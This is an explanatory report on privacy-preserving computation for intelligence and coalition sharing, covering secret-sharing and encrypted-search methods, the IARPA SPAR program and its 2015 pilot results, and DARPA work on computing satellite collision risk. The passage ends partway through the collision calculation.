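# Government research on privacy-preserving computation for coalition and intelligence sharing

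## The sharing problem and the cryptographic tools proposed for it

Secure computation covers cryptographic methods that compute on data without revealing it to those who do the computing. Two agencies could find the names common to their watch lists, or several navies could add up their supplies, without handing over their lists or inventories. Academic cryptographers worked out the principle in the 1980s. Two US government research funders, one for the military and one for the intelligence agencies, later paid to turn it into working systems, partly in the hope that agencies and allies would combine information they now keep apart.

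### Why allies and agencies hold data back

Even organizations with a common interest have reasons to withhold information from each other. In *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment*, Hogan, Luther and colleagues consider companies and agencies deciding which software flaws to fix first. Each would decide better if all of them pooled their records of past attacks, but sharing those records would reveal the victims' weak points and embarrass them.

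Shared intelligence can also reveal how someone obtained it. A report that a submarine left port at three in the morning suggests that a satellite or an agent was watching at the time. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, addresses this risk in its *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. Under these rules, agencies generally may not give foreigners intelligence that would reveal certain secret activities "directly or by inference", identify a source, or expose the most sensitive details of a collection system. They normally may not share intelligence about the recipient's own country either. They also need an ally's consent before passing intelligence it supplied to another ally, so each new coalition member adds to the permissions needed.

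A query can itself reveal sensitive information. An analyst who asks a foreign partner whether a certain person appears in its travel records reveals whom the analyst is looking for. *Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR)*, an information sheet from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, gives this as a main reason for wanting private database search.

Release rules also differ by country and level of classification, and officials habitually apply them more strictly than the text requires. Many US documents are marked NOFORN, which bars release to any foreign national, including those of close allies. One US official, quoted in Lawfare, described the American system as "information security policies and information sharing exceptions to these policies". Officials face much harsher penalties for sharing too much than for sharing too little. Partners have reasons to hesitate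 too. Byman (2025) mentions the political damage to an ally if its ties to US intelligence become public, and the fear that Washington will use intelligence to steer an ally's decisions. Pentagon officials told the US government's audit office that they had completed 26 of 33 planned changes to release procedures by May 2026 (GAO, 2026).

### The ordinary remedies

Officials who want to share classified intelligence with a foreign partner usually ask permission. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* distinguishes "disclosure", which means showing a foreign official something, from "release", which means giving them a copy to keep. An author can mark a report in advance as releasable to named countries, or put the shareable part below a "tearline" and the sensitive part above it. Otherwise the agency that produced the intelligence has to approve, and it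 normally has seven working days to answer a routine request. If it refuses, it must give written reasons, and the requester may propose milder wording. The partner receives a finished text, which is of little help if it wanted to check its own data against the original.

Engineers can connect two computer networks that hold material of different classification through a guard, a filter that passes only messages with permitted labels and formats. Allies also run shared networks for material that every member may see. Both make it faster to carry out a release decision, but a person still has to make the decision or write the rule.

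When a question is too sensitive to ask, the customer usually requests the whole database and searches the copy in a secure facility. This hides the question completely, but the owner has to disclose all of its data. IARPA points out that the copy also goes out of date, needs costly controls on access and retention, and contains private information about people of no interest.

A trusted third party could instead collect everyone's data, do the calculation and return only the result. The United Nations (2023) dismisses this option in a guide for official statisticians because most national statistical offices cannot legally pass sensitive data to any third party. States that distrust one another also have trouble finding a third party they all trust. According to *Privacy-Preserving Collaboration Using Cryptography*, a page on the US government site Digital.gov, collaboration on sensitive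 data has therefore either carried significant risk or not happened.

### DARPA, IARPA and the stages of a program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), does the same for the intelligence agencies. Both work through programs that last a few years, in which a program manager sets a technical goal and pays teams from universities and companies to reach it. Another office must then adopt the result for its own use, a step the US government calls transition.

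A program normally runs in phases with rising targets. *DARPA's Investments in Real World Cryptography* (Baron, 2019) laid out the plan for RACE, a DARPA program to build an anonymous messaging system for phones in hostile networks. One group of teams worked on the cryptography, another on disguising the traffic, and a third on the complete system, while a separate group played the attacker. The phases lasted 18, 12 and 18 months. The number of users was to grow from 10 to 100 to 10,000, and the attacker was to progress from only listening to interfering. For the complete system, the plan called for an architecture in the first phase, an integrated prototype in the second and a "full demo system" in the third.

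A demonstration shows that a system works, often on invented or stand-in data. In a pilot, intended users try the system on a limited problem for a limited time, often with real data. Operational use means routine use on real data for real work. Few projects anywhere have reached operational use. Of the 18 case studies the United Nations collected, 15 were at the concept or pilot stage and three were in production.

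### The tools

**Secure multiparty computation (MPC)** is a protocol in which several parties with private inputs x₁, …, xₙ compute an agreed function, (y₁, …, yₙ) = f(x₁, …, xₙ), and party i learns only its own output, yᵢ. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines this guarantee by comparison with a perfectly honest broker who takes everyone's inputs, computes f and returns the outputs. A protocol is secure if anything an attacker can achieve against it could also be achieved against the broker. MPC therefore replaces the trusted third party but has the same limits.

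The garbled circuit is a common way to build MPC, usually for two parties. The parties write the function as a network of logic gates. The first party assigns two random keys to every wire, one standing for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's table of results under those keys. It sends the second party the encrypted tables and the keys for its own inputs. The second party obtains the keys for its inputs through a protocol called oblivious transfer, which hides its choice of keys from the first party. It can then decrypt exactly one entry in each table and work through to the result, without learning whether each intermediate key stands for 0 or 1. This process is slow and requires a great deal of communication. The United Nations guide cites slowdowns of up to 10,000 times for typical database operations.

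**Secret sharing**, the other common basis for MPC, splits a value into pieces. In a (t, n) scheme, any t of the n pieces can restore the value, but fewer than t give no information about it, however much computing power their holders have.

**Homomorphic encryption** allows calculations on encrypted data, with a result that only the key holder can read. In some older schemes, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum. "Fully" homomorphic encryption allows any calculation, and Craig Gentry found the first such scheme in 2009. The method hides data from whoever does the computing, typically a rented server, but not from the key holder, who could decrypt every input. Allies that do not fully trust one another would therefore have to divide the key among themselves or combine the method with MPC.

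Several tools serve the more specific case of a data owner, who holds a database, and a querier, who wants to search it.

**Private information retrieval** lets a querier fetch a record from a database without the owner learning which record it was. Copying the entire database would also hide the choice, but the cryptography does it with less data transfer. The basic form does not stop the querier from learning more than the one record, so an owner who needs to keep the other records secret needs extra protection.

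**Searchable encryption** lets a server find matching records without decrypting them or learning the search terms. Most designs allow some **leakage** in exchange for speed. Leakage is anything a party can learn from a protocol or its results beyond what the parties meant to reveal. For example, the server may notice that two searches returned the same twelve records. Evans and colleagues cite several attacks that exploited such leakage, and they consider how best to balance leakage and speed an open problem.

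**Private set intersection (PSI)** reveals only the items that two or more lists have in common, or a function of those items. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example in *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)*. If Alice holds the letters {p, r, i, v, a, t, e} and Bob holds {s, e, c, r, t}, Alice learns {r, t, e} but not Bob's s and c. In this version, Bob learns no letters. The parties can also choose to learn only the number of matches, or a sum of figures attached to the matches.

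**Differential privacy** adds calibrated noise to published results so that they barely depend on any one person's record. A randomized calculation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.105. The noise hides individuals from readers of the results, but the people running the calculation may still see all the data unless they also use one of the other tools.

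### Adding up hospital berths

Suppose three navies, A, B and C, are planning a relief operation and want to know how many spare hospital berths they have together. A has 12, B has 7 and C has 20, and none wants to reveal its own figure. They agree to calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum.

Each navy splits its number into three shares. A picks 45 and 81 at random, then chooses the third share, 86, so that the sum, 212, ends in 12. B and C do the same. Each navy keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

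| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 12 berths | 45 | 81 | 86 | 12 |
| B's 7 berths | 33 | 90 | 84 | 7 |
| C's 20 berths | 71 | 8 | 41 | 20 |
| Subtotal modulo 100 | 49 | 79 | 11 | 39 |

Each navy adds the shares in its column and announces the subtotal. The subtotals 49, 79 and 11 add up to 139, which is 39 modulo 100, the correct total of 12 + 7 + 20. The method works only if the true total is below 100, so larger fleets would need a larger modulus. A has seen one share of B's number, 33, and that share would be equally likely if B had any number of berths from 0 to 99. A learns from the announced subtotals only that B and C have 27 berths between them, which it could have worked out from the total anyway.

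If C drops out, A and B can run the same protocol correctly and get 19. A then subtracts its own 12 and learns that B has 7. A would learn the same thing if an honest broker announced the total, so the cryptography has not failed. With three navies, any two can find the third's number by sharing their own with each other and subtracting both from the total.

The two navies had input privacy, which protects the data during the computation, but no output privacy, which protects against what the result itself reveals. To get output privacy, they must change what they publish. They could ask only whether they have at least 15 berths between them. A yes tells A that B has at least 3, but a series of such questions with different thresholds would soon reveal B's exact number. Adding noise to the total is not much help either, because with two contributors any noise large enough to hide one navy's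 figure would make the total useless for planning. This is a serious limit for intelligence agencies, because US release rules cover what a recipient can infer as well as what it reads.

### Dishonest parties and false inputs

The example so far assumes that every navy follows the protocol. Cryptographers call a party semi-honest if it follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it receives, and malicious if it may also break the protocol. The berth protocol is safe against a single semi-honest navy but not against a malicious one. A could wait until B and C have announced 79 and 11, and then announce 60 instead of its true subtotal, 49. B and C would believe that the total is 50, and only A would know that it is 39.

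Stronger protocols give each share a tag that its holder cannot forge, so the other parties can detect a changed share and stop. Even then, Evans and colleagues explain, a malicious party may be able to read the result first and withhold the last message, leaving the others without a result. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, proposed an intermediate level of protection for parties who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Its overhead is roughly a tenth that of one of the leading methods for full security against malicious parties. Officials buying a system can easily miss the difference. People without technical training tend to assume that encryption protects them against cheats, according to the United Nations guide, but most protocols based on homomorphic encryption have proofs only for semi-honest parties.

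No protocol can make a party enter true data. Suppose A enters 0 berths instead of its true 12 and then follows every rule. The protocol correctly returns 27. A can add 12 to get the true total, while B and C plan around a false one. An honest broker would have been fooled in the same way, so the standard definition of security does not count A's lie as an attack. PSI has a similar weakness, because a party can fill its list with guesses and learn which of them are on the other side's list.

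The parties can limit the damage somewhat by having the protocol reject impossible entries, such as 90 berths on a ship built with 50. They can also require each party to commit to its data cryptographically. In NIST's example, Alice can then prove to Bob that the list she is using now is the one she used earlier with Cai. These checks catch carelessness and inconsistency. A navy that committed to 0 berths on Monday can prove on Tuesday that it is still entering 0, but the others need an inspector, or a record signed by someone they already trust, to learn whether its berths are really full.

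## Private database search for intelligence agencies, 2006 to 2015

Between 2006 and 2015, IARPA funded two research programs meant to replace the copying of whole databases with encrypted search. The querier would receive only the records it asked for, and the data owner would not learn which ones they were. In a resulting pilot in July 2015, ten government operators searched real data through three competing systems.

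### From one search term to a full database

The earlier program, Automatic Privacy Protection (APP), ran from 2006 to 2010. The government funded four teams to make private information retrieval practical and a fifth to monitor queries for compliance with policy, according to *The Project*, a web page by a team at the University of California, Irvine. *Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR) Pilot Final Report*, by Fuller, Mitchell and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2015), describes APP as focused on searches of a single field, such as a surname, in modest-sized databases. The laboratory, a federally funded research center, evaluated the successor program for IARPA.

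Private information retrieval takes more computation as a database grows, because the owner's computer has to process every record for every query. If it skipped some records, the owner would know that the querier had not wanted those. *ESPADA* (Jarecki, Tsudik and colleagues, 2011) calls this a fundamental limitation. The paper contrasts an easy version of the search problem, nicknamed "Baby SPAR", with the full one. The easy version involves exact matches on one field among 100,000 records, at up to 100 times the response time of MySQL, a common unprotected database. The full version involves 100 million records, at less than ten times MySQL's response time. It also includes ranges, wildcards and combined conditions, a database that changes, and a check that each hidden query is allowed.

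IARPA set the full problem in its Security and Privacy Assurance Research (SPAR) program, which ran from October 2011 to June 2014. *Blind Seer* (Kolesnikov, Bellovin and colleagues, 2014) traces the program to ODNI's examination of how it should handle privacy. Four of the nine teams worked on database search, and others worked on private subscriptions to message streams and on homomorphic encryption. The results on homomorphic encryption help explain why IARPA did not rely on that more general tool. Even schemes limited to certain calculations were 10,000 to 1,000,000 times slower than unprotected computation, and IBM demonstrated its scheme on a database of only 100,000 records.

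The database teams avoided the heavy computation of private information retrieval by adding an independent server. This server holds an encrypted copy of the database that it cannot read, so it learns little from which records it accesses and can skip the rest.

### A query step by step

In *Blind Seer*, Pappas, Krell and colleagues give the example of a law enforcement agency that wants to search an airline's passenger lists for certain people. Their system, also called BLIND SEER, came from Columbia University and Bell Labs.

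1. The airline encrypts its passenger records, builds an encrypted index and sends both to the independent server. The server gets no key to the records.
2. The agency writes its query, for example "first name John and surname Smith". A policy check runs on the query while it is still hidden.
3. The agency and the server work through the index together and find the entries that match.
4. The server sends the agency the matching records, still encrypted.
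5. The agency obtains the keys to those records from the airline, which learns how many records the agency retrieved but not which ones.

The index is a tree. Each leaf represents one passenger and holds the searchable words from that passenger's record. Each node above the leaves holds all the searchable words from the records beneath it, so the root holds every searchable word in the database.

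BLIND SEER stores the words compactly in Bloom filters, which are rows of bits that all start at 0. To add a word, the airline applies 20 hash functions to it, which give 20 seemingly random positions, and sets the bits there to 1. A search for a word checks whether all 20 of its bits are 1. A word that is present always passes, but an absent word can also pass if other words have set all its bits. For t words, Pappas and colleagues use a row of 28.86t bits. The chance that a given bit is still 0 is then about e^(−20t/28.86t) = e^(−0.693), or one half. An absent word therefore passes with a probability of about (1/2)²⁰, or one in a million.

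The airline flips the filters' bits according to a random pattern called a mask. The server holds the masked filters and the agency knows the mask, so neither can read the filters alone. At each node the two run a garbled circuit, which hides each side's input from the other. The circuit removes the mask, tests the whole query and produces a single yes or no.

Suppose there are eight passengers, number 6 is John Smith, and no one else is called John or Smith. The root matches the query. The node for passengers 1 to 4 does not, so the search skips that half. The nodes for 5 to 8 and for 5 and 6 match, but the node for 7 and 8 does not. The search then finds number 6 after checking seven of the fifteen nodes. The saving grows with the database. With 100 million records and two branches at every node, a search that also had only one matching node at each level would take about 55 checks.

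The search takes longer on other databases. Fuller and colleagues imagine one in which every odd-numbered person is a John but not a Smith, and every even-numbered person is a Smith but not a John. A search for John Smith visits the entire tree and finds nobody, because every node above the leaves contains both names. If the Johns filled one half of the database and the Smiths the other, the same search would stop at the second level.

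These dead ends also leak information. If a node returns yes and both nodes below it return no, the agency can infer that there is a John and a Smith in that part of the database but no John Smith, when it should have learned nothing about either person. The server sees the same pattern of yes and no, though not the search terms. Over many queries the pattern reveals statistics about the data, so the designers let the owner rebuild the tree with fresh randomness. According to Kolesnikov and colleagues, a rebuild took about 20 minutes, compared with one to three days to set up the whole database.

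The existence of a match can also be sensitive. An agency checking flights for a wanted person expects no match, and an airline that learned of one might panic. BLIND SEER therefore lets the agency add a random number of fake paths through the search tree. Kolesnikov and colleagues proved that, with these fake paths, an observer's estimate of the chance of a match can at most double.

### Enforcing a policy on a hidden query

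The airline would not want to answer every query. It might require each search to name a person or to cover no more than a few days of flights. But it cannot read the queries, and it may want to keep its rules secret from the agency.

BLIND SEER writes the policy as another garbled circuit, which takes the agency's hidden query as input and checks whether it obeys the rules. No party sees the result, which remains a random-looking key that stands for 0 or 1. That key becomes an extra input to the search circuit at each node of the tree, and a node can output yes only if it contains the right words and the policy result is 1. If the policy result is 0, the root outputs no and the search ends as though there were no match. The independent server can run the policy check without reading the query or the rules.

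Fuller and colleagues found that the SPAR systems generally hid the difference between a refused search and an empty result from outsiders, but not from the querier or the server. For the pilot, all three teams added an option to tell the querier when the policy had blocked a search.

An agency could also cheat by submitting a harmless query for the policy check and a different one for the search. The first version of BLIND SEER relied on the querier not to do this, which *Malicious-Client Security in Blind Seer*, by Fisch, Vo and colleagues, calls "a major shortcoming". A later version used cryptography to ensure that the query that passed the check was the one used to search the index. IARPA required protection against such queriers in SPAR's second phase.

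IBM and the University of California, Irvine, planned to have the querier in their ESPADA system attach a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the hidden query obeyed the policy and reveal nothing else about it. ESPADA also offered a "warrant-based" option in which a judge set the rules instead of the data owner.

### Four designs

All four database teams worked from the same requirements, but they chose different indexes and different cryptography.

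| System | Developers | Index | Main cryptographic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIND SEER | Columbia University, Bell Labs | Tree of Bloom filters | Garbled circuits |
| ESPADA | IBM, University of California, Irvine | Inverted index, which lists the records that contain each term | Oblivious pseudorandom function |
| Stealth | Stealth Software Technologies | B-tree, a sorted tree for each field | Private information retrieval |
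| SPADE | Applied Communication Sciences and four universities | Prefix tree and B-tree | Conditional oblivious transfer, which hands over a secret only if hidden inputs meet a condition |

ESPADA's basic search depends on labels that only the owner can create. The owner uses a secret key k and a function F to turn any search term x into a random-looking label, F_k(x). For each term in a record, such as "surname = Kleinert", the owner derives a storage tag and an encryption key from the label, encrypts the record and files it under the tag. The owner then sends the encrypted records and their tags to the independent server. A counter makes the tags differ when several records contain the same term.

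To search for Kleinert, the querier needs the label for that name but cannot tell the owner the name. The two therefore run an oblivious pseudorandom function, a protocol in which the querier learns F_k(x) and the owner learns nothing about x. One version that Jarecki and colleagues list uses F_k(x) = H(x)^k, where H turns text into a number. The querier chooses a random exponent r and sends H(x)^r. The owner raises this to the power k and sends back the result. The querier then removes r to get H(x)^k.

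For example, suppose H turns "surname = Kleinert" into 3, the owner's key is 4 and all arithmetic is modulo 23. The label is 3⁴ = 81, or 12 modulo 23. The querier picks r = 5 and sends 3⁵, which is 13. The owner raises 13 to the fourth power and returns 18. Powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, and 5 × 9 = 45 is one more than a multiple of 11, so raising to the ninth power undoes raising to the fifth. The querier calculates 18⁹ and gets 12, the correct label. The owner has seen only 13, which could have come from any search term. The querier then uses the label to derive the tags, asks the server for the records filed under those tags and decrypts the records.

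A query with several conditions is harder than a query with one. ESPADA first finds the records that match one condition, then tests only those against the rest. This is fast if few records match the first condition. But a search on three conditions reveals to the server which encrypted records match the first and second, and which match the first and third, even if no record matches all three.

Stealth leaked less information than the other systems. It searched its index using private information retrieval, which hid from the server both the path a query took and whether the querier had fetched the same record before. This made searches slower, and during the research program Stealth could search only one field at a time. That limit made low leakage easier to achieve, because queries that combined conditions were the main source of leakage in the other systems.

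### Why the server must stay independent

SPAR's guarantees assume that the independent server does not collude with either side. In ESPADA, for example, the owner knows k, so it can calculate the tags for every surname in its database. If the server showed the owner which tags the querier had requested, the owner could match them to surnames and learn the query.

BLIND SEER is also vulnerable to collusion between the querier and the server. The querier knows the mask and the server holds the masked filters, so together they could remove the mask and test every record for any word without a policy check. ESPADA was the only one of the systems that still protected the data under such collusion.

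Fuller and colleagues believe that the independent server was crucial to SPAR's speed, and they describe choosing it as an important part of any sharing agreement. The server is a weaker version of the trusted third party that cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary. It cannot read the data alone, but both sides must still trust it not to pass what it sees to the other side. Two agencies of one government could perhaps ask a third agency to run it, but two rival governments would still need a third party they both trust.

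### Fast answers in the laboratory

Lincoln tested the systems on invented data. Varia, Price and colleagues explain in *Automated Assessment of Secure Search Systems* that the evaluators generated realistic-looking people from US census statistics and filled the longer text fields from public-domain novels. The largest database held 100 million records and took up 10 terabytes. For comparison, the evaluators ran the same queries on an unprotected MySQL or MariaDB database.

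SPAR had more than one speed target. Fuller and colleagues give the program's vision as a response time no more than five times that of an unprotected system, and cite a formal requirement of no more than ten times on a 10-terabyte database. IARPA's poster lists goals of 15 times for the first phase and eight times for the second. When scoring BLIND SEER in the second phase, Lincoln allowed five times the unprotected response time plus eight seconds.

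By the end of the second phase, the two remaining systems, BLIND SEER and ESPADA, answered many queries on the 10-terabyte database within three times the unprotected response time, a major advance on general-purpose secure computation. However, results varied greatly by query type. On the largest database, BLIND SEER met Lincoln's target for every exact-match and keyword query, but for at most a third of its range queries, such as a search for incomes between two figures.

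ESPADA sometimes ran faster than the unprotected database, but its speed depended heavily on the order of the conditions in a query. When the evaluators searched for a woman with a particular Social Security number, the search took less than a second with the number first. It took a full day with the sex first, because the system had to start from every woman in the database. The evaluators therefore wrote their test queries with the rarest condition first, and an analyst would have to know the data well enough to do the same.

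Stealth was slower, but its response times were predictable. In the first phase, a search of the largest database took roughly 13.1 + 0.082x seconds, where x is the number of records returned, so a search that returned 100 records took about 21 seconds. An ordinary database can answer a simple search in milliseconds, and IARPA put Stealth's overhead at a factor of 600.

These tests showed what the designs could do under good conditions. The teams knew the structure of the databases months ahead. Lincoln tailored the queries to what each system could handle and used fast servers on an isolated network. Each team sent people to the laboratory for its test week, and Varia and colleagues report that these team members often spent the first day or two fixing bugs.

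Lincoln also checked the teams' mathematical proofs against IARPA's 12 security requirements and found that the systems met most of them. The proofs covered only the protocols, and Lincoln did not examine the software for vulnerabilities. It recommended studying what an attacker could learn by combining the leakage with outside information.

### The July 2015 pilot

IARPA then chose BLIND SEER, ESPADA and Stealth for a pilot with a real data owner and a real querier. Fuller and colleagues identified both only in a separate addendum. The pilot ran in a classified cloud that the developers could not access, so Lincoln's staff had to install the systems, with help by phone and email. Only one system was ready when the pilot began.

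Ten operators used the systems through a web page that Lincoln had built. They knew the systems only as A, B and C. After training, they ran queries from a script and, if time allowed, tried their own searches. Lincoln collected their 202 distinct queries and later ran them automatically on each system and on an unprotected MySQL database.

| | Median time, simple queries | Median time, complex queries | Longest time | Queries answered correctly, of 202 |
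|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIND SEER | 145 seconds | 343 seconds | 14.9 hours | 156 |
| ESPADA | 1.1 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 57 minutes | 190 |
| Stealth | 18 seconds | 19 seconds | 3 minutes | 199 |
| Unprotected MySQL | 0.03 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 52 seconds | 202 |

The medians come from the first run. The longest times also cover a second run, after Lincoln had added new records. In the first run, BLIND SEER took on average about 730 times as long as MySQL, ESPADA about 49 times and Stealth about nine times. Stealth, which IARPA had rated slowest in the laboratory, was the only one within the tenfold requirement. ESPADA was faster on most queries, but a few that did not suit its index took very long. BLIND SEER's slowness may have been partly due to a mistake by the evaluators, who had to convert the data in a hurry and ended up with 1.7 million distinct records and 8.3 million duplicates.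 BLIND SEER works best on varied data. Its developers later reported making it at least five times faster, but Lincoln did not check this.

The operators generally found the systems easy to use and the speed acceptable, with BLIND SEER as the main exception. Some managed only two BLIND SEER queries in a half-hour session. The operators cared more about consistent response times than about the average, because they needed to know whether to wait for an answer or start on something else. They also expected searches that returned more records to take longer, which was true of Stealth but often not of the other two systems.

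This approval is weak evidence for the encryption itself. Lincoln had wanted the operators to try an unprotected database as a control, but the data was too sensitive. Several operators thought the web page was better than the one they normally used, and Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that the page may largely explain the positive opinions.

BLIND SEER could not search for fragments of only three letters. It should have rejected such queries, but it returned incomplete results without a warning. An analyst could have mistaken these for complete results and concluded that a person was not in the data.

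### Rules, users and updates

Lincoln tested policy enforcement separately, on invented insurance records outside the classified cloud. It based three rules on those of the real data owner. A query had to include a certain yes-or-no field set to 0, ask for dates between March 1 and June 1, 2015, and cover a range shorter than 94 days. Lincoln then sent each system 909 queries, of which 164 obeyed the rules and 745 broke them.

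BLIND SEER blocked all 745 forbidden queries, but it also rejected 101 of the 164 valid ones. Those 101 were all the valid queries that joined several groups of conditions with "or". It may have blocked many of the forbidden queries because they had the same form, rather than by applying the rules.

ESPADA rejected about 66 valid queries and allowed about 235 forbidden ones. It could check which fields a query used, but not which values. Its policy language also required a separate entry for each permitted form of query, so the three rules needed more than 600 entries. Stealth accepted almost every valid query but also allowed more than half of the forbidden ones, including all those with the wrong dates. It could only forbid particular things and could not require a query to include a field.

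Fuller and colleagues write in their executive summary that SPAR technology can enforce the requested policy and block all invalid queries. In their detailed results, only BLIND SEER did this, and it also refused most valid queries. They attribute these problems to the software rather than the underlying cryptography, and the teams had little time to adapt to the rules. Still, a data owner relying on these prototypes would have had to choose between a system that refused valid queries and one that answered queries the owner had forbidden.

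The teams had also added features for the pilot that Lincoln never reviewed for security. The most important let users combine search conditions in Stealth's system, which performed best with real users. Stealth had given Lincoln only a short description of the method, so nobody outside the company had thoroughly checked it. According to that description, the method reveals how many records match each condition separately.

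Other limits would have ruled out most everyday use:

- The pilot software served one user at a time and applied one policy to everyone.
- It could search only a single table. It could not perform a join, which links tables, for example to find the travel records of everyone on a separate watch list.
- An administrator had to decide in advance which fields users could search, and had to reload all the data to change this.
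- It had no good way to match names with variant spellings or typing errors, which are common in real records.

Updates were another problem. The real database received millions of new records a day. Adding 500,000 took Stealth about 1.6 hours, BLIND SEER 16 hours and ESPADA 38 hours. The systems kept new records in separate, less efficient indexes, so searches would slow as those indexes grew. Fuller and colleagues concluded that agencies could deploy SPAR within these limits in an urgent case, but that sustained deployment would need better handling of updates and different policies for different users.

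### Better suited to new data than to old

The operators told Lincoln that SPAR was slower than their current systems but could give them access to data they did not have. One wrote, "This provides a capability I don't have", and added that they would accept the slower speed unless something faster became available.

Lincoln agreed, judging that SPAR would be hard to introduce where two organizations already shared data, because users would notice the slower searches but not the gain in privacy. It expected users to tolerate the delay where they would otherwise have no access at all.

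The pilot supports the first half of this judgment well, since all three systems were slower on average than an ordinary database and could do less. The second half depends on whether data owners would agree to such searches, which the pilot did not test because IARPA had selected the use case and arranged for both sides to cooperate. Operators can say that they would accept a slow search of new data, but only the owner can decide to allow it. An owner that had so far refused to share would presumably want to know how much the leakage revealed and whether the system would enforce the owner's rules, and SPAR had not yet settled either question.

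IARPA later released the pilot report to the public. Its notice, *IARPA Releases Research Report on Security and Privacy Assurance*, describes a demonstration and names no agency that had put the systems into operational use. Some of the evaluators later contributed to a wider survey, *SoK* (Fuller, Varia and colleagues, 2017). It lists 13 commercial products with some form of encrypted search, but notes that only a few existing systems consider enforcing rules. Without that feature, a system can still protect a company's own files on a rented server, but it cannot assure a data owner that another agency or government is asking only the questions they agreed on.

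## Computing satellite collision risk without revealing orbits, 2010 to 2026

DARPA funded research on encrypted arithmetic through its program PROCEED (Programming Computation on Encrypted Data), which ran from 2011 to 2015, while IARPA was funding encrypted search. According to *Maturity and Performance of Programmable Secure Computation*, a survey of PROCEED's results, the program developed several kinds of secure computation and tried to make them faster. One test problem was to determine whether two satellites may collide when neither operator will show the other a precise orbit.

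In February 2009 the American communications satellite Iridium 33 hit a Russian one, Cosmos 2251. Ground telescopes had indicated that they would miss each other, but instrument data from even one of the satellites would have indicated otherwise, according to Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions*. The crash left more than 1,800 pieces of debris over ten centimeters across (Suh, Hibbard and colleagues, 2024, *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis*). In 2010 DARPA asked teams of cryptographers to find a way for operators to use their satellites' instrument data jointly without disclosing it.

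Companies fear that competitors could use exact positions to work out what a satellite can do, whether it still functions and how long it will last. Governments fear that an enemy could use the data to aim anti-satellite weapons. Suh and colleagues also mention a near-collision in 2021 between China's Tiangong space station and American Starlink satellites, which they blame partly on geopolitical tension and a lack of transparency.

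The 2009 crash is an imperfect example because Cosmos 2251 was defunct and had no operator with precise data to contribute. Secure computation helps only if each object has someone who knows its orbit better than the public does. For debris, only the owner of a private tracking catalog might have that knowledge.

### The probability of a collision

Operators call a close approach a conjunction. At the moment when the satellites are closest, operator 1's satellite has an estimated position r₁, a velocity v₁ and a radius R₁. Operator 1 also has a three-by-three covariance matrix Σ₁, which describes how uncertain the position is in each direction and how the errors are related. Operator 2 has the corresponding values r₂, v₂, R₂ and Σ₂. The standard calculation, as Suh and colleagues describe it, assumes that both satellites are spheres passing each other in straight lines and that their position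 errors are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped).

1. Subtract one position from the other, and one velocity from the other. The length of r₁ − r₂ is the predicted miss distance, r₀.
2. Add the uncertainties, Σ = Σ₁ + Σ₂, and the radii, R = R₁ + R₂. The satellites collide if their centers come within R of each other.
3. Look along the direction of relative motion, so that the encounter becomes a flat picture with two axes. The x axis points along the predicted miss and the z axis is perpendicular to it. Σ shrinks to a two-by-two matrix, C.
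4. Add up the probability of all position errors that would bring the satellites into contact:

P = 1 / (2π√|C|) · ∬_D exp(−½ uᵀC⁻¹u) dx dz

Here u = (x, z) is a possible error in the predicted relative position, and uᵀ is the same pair written as a row. |C| is the determinant of C, which measures the overall spread of the errors, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. D is a disk of radius R centered at distance r₀ from the origin. The exponential makes small errors more likely than large ones, and the factor in front makes the probabilities add up to 1.

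Suppose the combined radius is 10 meters, the predicted miss distance is 200 meters and the errors are equally large in all directions. One operator's position has a standard error of 60 meters and the other's 80. Variances add, so the combined error is √(60² + 80²) = 100 meters. The disk is so small that the probability is close to R²/(2σ²) · exp(−r₀²/(2σ²)), where σ is the combined error. That gives 0.005 × e⁻², or about one in 1,500. If better data halves both errors and leaves the predicted miss distance unchanged, the probability falls to about one in 140,000. An operator might use fuel to avoid the first risk but ignore the second, so the precise data that operators keep to themselves is valuable.

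### Why secret decimals are slow

The hospital-berth protocol only had to add whole numbers, which each navy could do on its own shares. Multiplying two secret-shared numbers requires the parties to exchange messages, and working with decimals is harder still.

Computers normally store a decimal in floating-point form, as a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that places the point. To add 7.1 × 10⁶ and 2.5 × 10², a computer first shifts the second number four places. When the numbers are secret, the protocol has to hide the shift from every party, since it would reveal how large the numbers are. This makes addition even slower than multiplication, as Krips and Willemson explain in *Hybrid Model of Fixed and Floating Point Numbers in Secure Multiparty Computations*. Fixed-point numbers, with the point always in the same place, avoid this problem, but one format then has to hold both positions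 of several million meters and probabilities of one in a million. Krips and Willemson kept floating-point numbers but treated the digits as fixed-point while calculating functions such as square roots, which made some of these functions up to 18 times faster.

The collision formula also needs exponentials and, in its usual numerical form, the error function, which gives the area under part of a bell curve. One way to calculate the integral is to cut the disk into thin strips. If the errors along the two axes are independent, with standard deviations σₓ and σ_z, a strip of width Δx at position x contributes

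Δx · 1/(√(2π)σₓ) · exp(−x²/(2σₓ²)) · erf(h/(√2σ_z)),

where h = √(R² − (x − r₀)²) is half the strip's height and erf is the error function. A program adds up many such strips.

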